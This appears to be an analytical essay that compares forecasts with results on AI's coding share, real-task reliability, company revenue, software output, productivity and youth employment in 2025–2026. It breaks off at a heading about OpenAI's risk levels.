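Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as a few years earlier. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

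As with Amodei's 90 percent claim, a high share of code written by Claude does not show that people write less code. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80 percent, she still writes 160 lines herself, 60 percent more than before. She would write less than before only if Claude's share of the 800 lines exceeded 87.5 percent. She also has to direct Claude and review its code, which a line count does not measure.

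The increase in total code is more informative than the share, because it shows that engineers are producing more than before. But AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that people would not have bothered to write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the increase still implies a large effect on research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could complete only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that either code has begun to replace other research work, for instance because people run an experiment instead of thinking through an idea,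 or the extra code is worth less per line.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader of Kwa's post objected that a team that can produce code more easily can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since Anthropic has not published data on how useful its extra code is.

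Anthropic has published a few success rates, which are more useful than line counts. On the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Outsiders cannot compare this with results from other companies because they don't know how long the tasks would take people.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

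In September 2026, OpenAI published how often AI had succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. In November it released a longer, more detailed series that used a revised method. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

According to Naam, AI reached an 80 percent success rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower. Naam raised it because AI can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as when a researcher sets an ambiguous or impossible task or when a tool breaks. If 5 percent of tasks were impossible, for example, a model that succeeded on 76 percent of all tasks would succeed on 80 percent of the possible ones (0.76 / 0.95). Its 80 percent horizon on possible tasks would then be the length at which it succeeds on 76 percent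 of all tasks, which is longer because success rates fall as tasks get longer. Naam says his main conclusions hardly depend on the adjustment, but it makes OpenAI's number hard to compare with Google's, which he seems to have left as published.

### A gap of 33 times

Naam compares these results with estimates from benchmarks. He converts ECI scores into 80 percent time horizons, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. This gives about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure of 16 minutes, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its real figure of 9 minutes. The two estimates presumably differ because the companies' models have different scores.

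Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR uses the time a task takes skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures describe how long their own experts would take, this difference alone could shrink the gap from a factor of 33 or 41 to about 3 or 4. Naam accepts that it explains some of the gap but stresses that the total is well above ten.

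Another part of the difference may come from the conversion, since the 9-hour estimate was extrapolated from index scores, not measured. METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

The rest probably reflects real differences between benchmarks and work, like those that led maintainers to reject many AI-written fixes that had passed automated tests.

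#### How long the gap would take to close

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as the benchmark horizon roughly has, it will grow from 16 minutes to 9 hours in about 20 months. At the same rate, closing Google's 41-fold gap would take a little over 21 months.

On this reading, real work is 20 months behind the benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 20 months before October 2026 with a 50 percent horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, which implies roughly 10 to 15 minutes at 80 percent. AI at OpenAI in autumn 2026 would then be about as reliable on real tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on METR's. The benchmark horizon would keep growing as the real-work horizon grew, so the ratio between them would stay at 33, but forecasts for real work would only need to be delayed by less than two years.

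Naam rejects this reading because he finds that the benchmark and real-task horizons are not improving at the same pace. He reports that from June to October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If it doubled only once a year, it would take five years to reach 9 hours. The benchmark horizon would meanwhile grow eightfold each year, so the gap between the two would widen from 33-fold to about 130-fold within 12 months.

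Four months is a short period for such a strong conclusion. The benchmark trend predicts only one doubling in that time, and a change in the kind of work staff gave to AI could hide it. People tend to hand over harder or vaguer jobs as models improve, which lowers the success rate for a given length of task. Staff also learn which jobs AI does well and how to describe them, which can raise the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

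Naam has strong evidence about how reliable AI is now, but weaker evidence about how fast its reliability is growing. The OpenAI and Google results both indicate that AI is much less reliable on real work than benchmark horizons suggest, even though both companies have an interest in looking advanced. Only OpenAI's series measures growth over time.

### How both findings could be true

METR studied Anthropic, and Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, so one company may benefit more from AI than the others. But the findings could both be true of a single company, because METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve, while Naam's figures describe how long a task AI can reliably complete. A person can direct AI, one task at a time, through the short tasks that make up much of a research project.

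Suppose a researcher gives AI a task that would take her 16 minutes. She spends 2 minutes explaining it and 2 minutes checking the result, and one time in five she has to do it herself. On average she spends 2 + 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 minutes, less than half the time the task would have taken her. If such tasks make up 60 percent of her work and AI doesn't affect the rest, her work takes 67 percent as long as before, so she works about 1.5 times as fast.

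Unreliable AI can be worth using on long tasks as well. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of completing an 8-hour task, and assigning and checking the work takes 15 minutes, the researcher saves an average of 0.3 × 480 − 15 = 129 minutes per attempt. She can therefore delegate tasks up to the 80 percent horizon with some confidence, but longer ones can also be worth delegating. She can also run several agents at once. The calculation assumes that she can recognise a failure quickly, which is often untrue in research, where a flawed experiment may look fine for weeks.

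This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where most of the benefit came from assistance and people still ran the research. It also fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research projects but chose poor directions. A company whose researchers supply the direction could gain a lot from such agents long before the agents can do a week of research alone.

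METR's finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's claim about growth. If models improve twice as fast on the AECI but only slowly on real research tasks, part of the acceleration is confined to well-specified problems. AI's help with research would then grow less than the index suggests, and faster benchmark progress would do less to speed up the next round of research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

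Anthropic's own data could help settle the question. Naam criticizes the company for publishing much less detail about its internal use of AI than OpenAI does. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of how fast AI is progressing at the company. The most useful addition would be monthly success rates by length of task, including for the unreleased models that METR's estimate depends on.

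## Revenue and business use: forecasts and results

AI companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters expected, although growth slowed in the autumn of 2026. The share of people and firms using AI rose more slowly than revenue. Much of the difference came from existing customers, who spent far more.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, participants in AI Digest's survey gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), seven forecasters answered the same question with a median of $15.7 billion. They also gave a 25 percent chance to a total above $29.8 billion, so they considered a total that high plausible.

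Epoch AI considers several explanations for the survey's error. One is that participants may have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025 instead of the annualized figure at the end of it. If annualized revenue rose at a constant percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during the year, the companies took in about $15.4 billion over the 12 months (24 / ln 4.75), which is close to the median forecast. Misreading the question could therefore, in principle, explain nearly all of the error.

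However, there is little sign that many people misread the question. Of the 33 participants who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to full-year revenue, while the rest were vague. Lifland points out that AI Digest gave participants annualized figures to start from. Anyone who multiplied those figures would have produced an annualized forecast, whatever they thought the question meant.

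The starting figure was also out of date, because AI Digest's total of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. On this calculation, the old baseline accounts for $5.8 billion of the error, or 40 percent, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the other $8.6 billion.

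But this assumes that participants treated $4.7 billion as a December figure. Many were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. At 2.5 times a year, $4.7 billion in August becomes $6.4 billion in December and $16 billion a year later, which was the median forecast. Participants who reasoned this way had already accounted for the baseline being out of date, so their whole error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, and even threefold growth from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

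### The forecasts for 2026

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The latest figures are $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November. Together they make about $131 billion, nearly 1.5 times the forecast.

*AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, even though it describes unusually fast progress. In its scenario, the leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. OpenAI was bringing in close to $50 billion a year by the end of that month, and Anthropic had already reached around $65 billion.

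Anthropic underestimated its own growth even more. In October 2025 it forecast annualized revenue for 2026 of $20 billion in its base case and $26 billion in its optimistic case, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. The optimistic figure is less than a third of the company's annualized revenue a year later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more accurate about the company's rank. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year. Epoch AI projected that this would happen in mid-2026 if the companies kept growing at their existing rates, about 10 times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 times for OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported revenue of $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's was about $7 billion.

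Some forecasts now look too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he says may prove too optimistic. His total may include companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, but few other specialist developers earn much. If the two companies finish the year at a combined $142 billion, his forecast will be too high by a factor of about 1.6, the same factor by which the superforecasters' forecast was too low. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that extending the trends gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, although they found it hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Their total of $160 billion will probably be closer to the result than Todd's forecast or the superforecasters'.

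OpenAI's November figure was also nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

| Forecast of annualized revenue | Predicted | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $131 billion |
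| *AI 2027*: leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI), at least $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Anthropic: its own revenue, 2026 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion |
| Extended trends: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $160 billion | $131 billion |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| OpenAI: its own revenue, fourth quarter of 2026 | about $62 billion | $50 billion |

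### How reliable the revenue figures are

Anthropic's figures became more reliable when it prepared to go public, because it had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* report figures from those filings. OpenAI remains private, and much of the press reporting on its revenue relies on anonymous sources.

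| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: $81 billion run rate, 31 October | Company filing |
| Anthropic: $16.96 billion revenue, July to September | Company filing |
| Anthropic: $65 billion run rate, end of July | Press reports |
| OpenAI: close to $50 billion annualized, end of September | Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in an interview |
| OpenAI: $50 billion annualized, end of November | Unnamed sources |
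| OpenAI: $10 billion revenue, July to September | Unnamed source; the company declined to comment |
| OpenAI: nearly $70 billion annual recurring revenue, September | Unnamed sources |

The last figure, $70 billion, is probably wrong or uses a different measure. Mills (2026) reported it in *Scoop* on 29 September. Six weeks later, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, in The Straits Times, gave OpenAI's revenue for the whole quarter, which is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If revenue was growing steadily by 50 percent a quarter, the annual rate at the end of September would have been about $49 billion (the average times the square root of 1.5). This agrees with Friar's figure but not with $70 billion.

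Anthropic had an annualized run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI calculates its annualized figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. If a few large customers run an unusual amount of work in one month, that usage is projected over the whole year.

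The two companies also account for cloud sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the model's developer receives $60, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and OpenAI would record $60 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it appears in the published figures. The difference matters less for the forecasts, since most of them were about revenue as the companies reported it.

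### The slowdown in autumn 2026

You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of 7.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of October, as it was in September and November, the combined total was then about $131 billion. That would mean growth had slowed since August to between two- and threefold a year.

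Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, but its annualized revenue then barely changed for two months. Unnamed sources cited by the Hindustan Times blame this mainly on the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model.

In spring, Todd suggested watching whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold. From the end of July to the end of October, its run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace of only 2.4-fold a year. This is evidence against a lasting acceleration, but three months is a short period. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, Ehsan (2026) describes a surge in October alone and a company warning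 that growth may slow sharply.

Before the slowdown, You and Bye had offered a possible reason for one. They suggest that coding agents became good enough for widespread use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which brought a burst of new spending. OpenAI had a similar burst after it released ChatGPT, with revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this view, revenue follows a series of S-curves, and another burst depends on AI becoming good enough at another large category of work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation.

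A shortage of computing power is another possible cause of the slowdown, since a company can't sell more AI than it can run. Todd predicted in spring that this would limit Anthropic's growth. If he was right, the slowdown is weaker evidence about demand. But a shortage would not easily explain why OpenAI's customers bought less in autumn than the company had planned to sell.

### Use by workers, firms and the public

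Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected workers to use AI for about 4 percent of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent, according to Todd. That was 1.4 times the forecast, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast in the AI Digest survey. Todd's own forecast was 12 percent by 2027, which would require the share to double again. The measure counts a task as AI-assisted regardless of how much time the model saves.

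The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of firms about AI. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether it uses AI in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share of firms using AI rose sharply when the wording changed, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth in AI use. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new wording.

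Large firms have gone further. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, meaning extending them beyond trials. Only 37 percent of all respondents reported any effect on earnings. These percentages cover different groups, so they don't show how many of the firms scaling agents profit from them. A firm could also report an effect if AI changed its profit by only a fraction of a percent. Some benefits may arrive later, once firms have changed how they work.

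ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI's goal of the end of 2025, though probably by less than a year. It had more than 800 million in October 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that by November 2026 about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies a total of about 1.2 billion. Weekly users grew by less than half in about a year, while OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled.

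#### More spending by existing customers

Anthropic's filing helps explain why revenue grew so much faster than the number of users. The company reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, this means that a group of customers who together spent $100 on Claude a year ago now spends about $900, including those who cut back or left.

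Anthropic's 12-month revenue rose by about 1,200 percent, or 13-fold, over the same year. If the two figures cover comparable periods, about 9 of every 13 dollars Anthropic now earns come from existing customers and the other 4 from new ones. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI does not measure increased spending by existing customers.

The number of Anthropic customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months also rose, from just over 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026. These included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

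### What revenue shows about usefulness

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on a test's answers, but customers lose their own money if they pay for a model that doesn't help. Revenue is also evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

Price usually understates value, because competition lets customers keep much of the benefit. In Todd's example, a person would charge $30 for a one-hour coding task that Anthropic's agents do for $0.30. If the work is equally good and needs no checking, the customer saves $29.70, while Anthropic records $0.30 in revenue. If rivals then halve their prices, revenue falls unless use at least doubles, even though the tool is as useful as before. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, so part of its recent slowdown could reflect lower prices rather than less use.

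Revenue also overstates usefulness for other reasons. Anthropic mostly charges by the amount of AI a customer uses, not by results. If an agent fails at a task four times and succeeds on the fifth, the customer may pay for all five attempts. Firms also spend money on experiments they later abandon. A 900 percent retention rate suggests most of Anthropic's customers found enough value to continue, but they could still be running larger experiments. Employees may use more AI because their managers want them to.

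Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Revenue from such companies is weak evidence of Claude's value to an ordinary firm, because they use it to build other AI models.

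#### Dependence on coding

Programming explains much of Anthropic's revenue growth, but published figures don't give its exact share. In October 2025, Claude Code was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, about 14 percent of Anthropic's total, which was approaching $7 billion. By early February 2026, Claude Code's annual rate had passed $2.5 billion. These figures leave out other companies' programming tools that run on Claude, so programming's share was higher.

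This concentration limits what revenue can show about AI's usefulness in other work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and they were already used to software tools. Rapid growth in their spending is strong evidence that AI helps with programming, but weak evidence that it will help nurses or lawyers as much. Anthropic's five largest customers also provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one switched to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue could fall sharply even though AI had become no less useful.

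OpenAI's revenue is more varied. Its president, Greg Brockman, says business customers now provide most of it, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Revenue from advertising in ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion a year. It comes from advertisers who want to reach ChatGPT's users, who may pay nothing themselves.

### Revenue and investment

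A company can increase its revenue by selling below cost, so spending matters too. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Much of that spending paid for research and future models rather than serving current customers. Still, customers have not shown that they would pay enough to cover the full cost of developing and running the models they use.

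Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its computing and infrastructure expenses fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a misleading guide to its business. Most of that loss was money Anthropic did not spend, recorded because accounting rules count a rise in the value of certain investors' claims as a loss.

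Both companies have committed to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $452 billion of that by the end of 2030. OpenAI has around $750 billion in computing commitments by the end of the decade. Anthropic's $452 billion and OpenAI's $750 billion total about $1.2 trillion in a little over four years, or nearly $290 billion a year. The companies' combined annualized revenue would have to grow 2.2-fold to match that average, which excludes staff and other costs.

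Companies have to book computing power years before they know how much customers will use, so these commitments reflect the demand the companies expect, not how useful AI already is. If revenue keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will match the average annual commitment in about 11 months. If growth falls to 50 percent a year, which would still be very fast for companies of this size, that will take nearly two years.

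## Output, jobs, harms and public concern: forecasts and results

By late 2026, programmers using AI were writing far more code, but economists found only small effects on productivity and employment across the United States. Most forecasters had expected little change in the wider economy by then. Participants in the AI Digest survey were less accurate about two other effects, underestimating one of the risk ratings that OpenAI would give its models and overestimating public concern.

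### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

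| Measure | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to "weak links", the steps that AI has sped up much less than writing code. People still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it.

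The size of this effect depends on how easily extra code can replace human effort, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which code and human effort start out equally important, that value gives

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, C is the amount of code and H is human effort, all equal to 1 before AI. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code it would rise only to 1.26. But if people also got through 10 percent more review work, 2.8 times the code would raise output to 1.36. At this stage, slightly faster review is worth more than any further increase in code.

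Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or users need more time to find them.

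The study has no direct measure of quality and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just before starting a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption, which makes this bias less likely.

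#### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to the target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first adopted AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the increase was 50 percent.

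Setting a target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The added pull requests were larger than before, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, although some damage, such as code that nobody fully understands, may take more than a few months to cause trouble.

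The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so He et al. treat its results as an upper bound. The gain was small in the company's old code, and many large firms depend on old code.

Estimates for programmers as a whole are much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) applied a program trained to recognise AI-written code to 30 million commits by 160,000 programmers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States and has raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 percent. The 3.6 percent is hard to compare with the 180 percent for commits, which applies to people who adopted every generation of tools, including the newest agents.

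### National output and productivity

The American economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, since growth reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell to 0.2 percent by the fourth.

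AI contributed to this growth mainly through the building and equipping of data centres. The government's first estimate was that business investment, excluding housing, grew 12.7 percent and investment in information-processing equipment grew 37.4 percent (Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

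AI investment's net contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) depends on how much of the equipment was imported, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that pays for foreign chips, GDP rises by only $40 billion. In *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist James Hamilton concludes that AI investment made a big contribution, but that the net contribution was more modest after subtracting imports. If Slok did not subtract imports, his estimate overstates the net contribution.

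Building a data centre also raises GDP, even if nobody finds a good use for the AI it runs. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI helps people work. US productivity rose at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1 percent over the year, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

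The extra 0.7 points are hard to credit to AI, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, almost three years into the faster period. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, conclude that the faster growth mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely in the future. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

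Goldman Sachs had reached a similar conclusion in March. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that the bank found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. Both findings can be true if few people work on those uses.

A small effect would be hard to see in productivity data. If workers use AI for tasks that took up 4 percent of their hours, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 30 percent, total hours fall by 1.2 percent and productivity rises by about the same amount. Spread over three years, that adds 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Measured productivity growth changed by 1.5 points between the second and third quarters of 2026.

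Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, point out that the national accounts have no line for AI, so they had to estimate its effect indirectly from industry data. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Surveys of managers are more favorable. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report that American executives see productivity gains from AI and expect larger ones, but that measured gains are smaller than perceived ones. METR's programmers made the same kind of error when they thought AI had sped them up. The executives may also be noticing real improvements, such as better service, that productivity statistics don't measure.

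#### Prices

Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, has long argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation. But Carollo and colleagues find that demand from the data-centre construction boom has so far driven up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

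Warsh's argument concerns what happens once firms use AI widely, so this doesn't refute it. His deputy, Philip Jefferson, expects new technology to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Neither gave a date or a number, so nobody can grade these forecasts precisely.

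### Employment

National data showed no sign of mass job losses. American employers had 7.5 million open jobs in September 2026, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. But employers can also shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave. This hurts first-time job seekers most, so researchers have looked for effects among young people.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Stanford University's "Canaries" research. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

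The 19 percent is a gap in employment between exposed and other occupations, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100,000 young people. If employment falls to 90,000 in the exposed group and grows to 111,000 in the other, the gap is 19 percent, although the exposed group lost 10 percent of its jobs. Some of the people missing from the exposed occupations may also be working elsewhere.

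Wu, by contrast, found no effect on recent graduates. Both results could be correct, because many 22-year-olds have no degree, and a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in sales. AI would then have reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations without reducing the number of graduates in work. That graduate could still be worse off, especially if the sales job pays less.

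Remote work is a rival explanation for the Stanford gap. Many occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home. If firms have found it harder to train beginners remotely, they might hire fewer of them even without AI. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much AI can help with them.

Reviews of the evidence differ in emphasis. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small but that it may be partly responsible for the difficult job market for new graduates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Contrary to the Stanford study, Highfill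 and Samuels' main model associates AI with a shift toward younger workers. Because the model compares industries rather than occupations, it could miss a loss of entry-level jobs in one occupation if the same industry hired young people for others.

AI has therefore probably not reduced total employment much. It may have made some first jobs harder to get, but the evidence does not yet show how much of that difficulty AI has caused.

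### Dated predictions about jobs

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Altman: AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, except arguably in programming |
| Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2026–2030 | Not yet due |
| Todd, 2025: most of the economy will carry on as normal "for a while" | None | Right so far |

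AI Forecast Ledger provides further evidence against Hinton's prediction, reporting that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 percent, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. That period starts two years before his prediction and ends two years after its deadline, so it doesn't isolate the five years he meant, but the workforce clearly did not collapse.

If Altman meant agents that do a whole job, and not coding agents that a programmer supervises, his prediction also failed in 2026.

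In May 2025 Amodei gave a range of one to five years, which ends in May 2030. The first year has passed without losses on that scale. His wording makes the claim hard to refute, as does his "could" about powerful AI in 2026. The 19 percent gap in the Stanford study is in the direction he predicted, but it measures one age group in the most exposed occupations against peers, so it cannot be compared directly with his figure of half.

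Forecasters who expected little change have been the most accurate so far. Todd says that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. He also argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so a forecaster can expect small effects at first and still expect a transformation later.

Hanania finds the lack of disruption puzzling, given how accurate many predictions of AI improvement have been. It is less puzzling if most of the effects were predicted for later. But it is evidence against the view that each jump in test scores would bring visible job losses within a year.

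### OpenAI's risk levels

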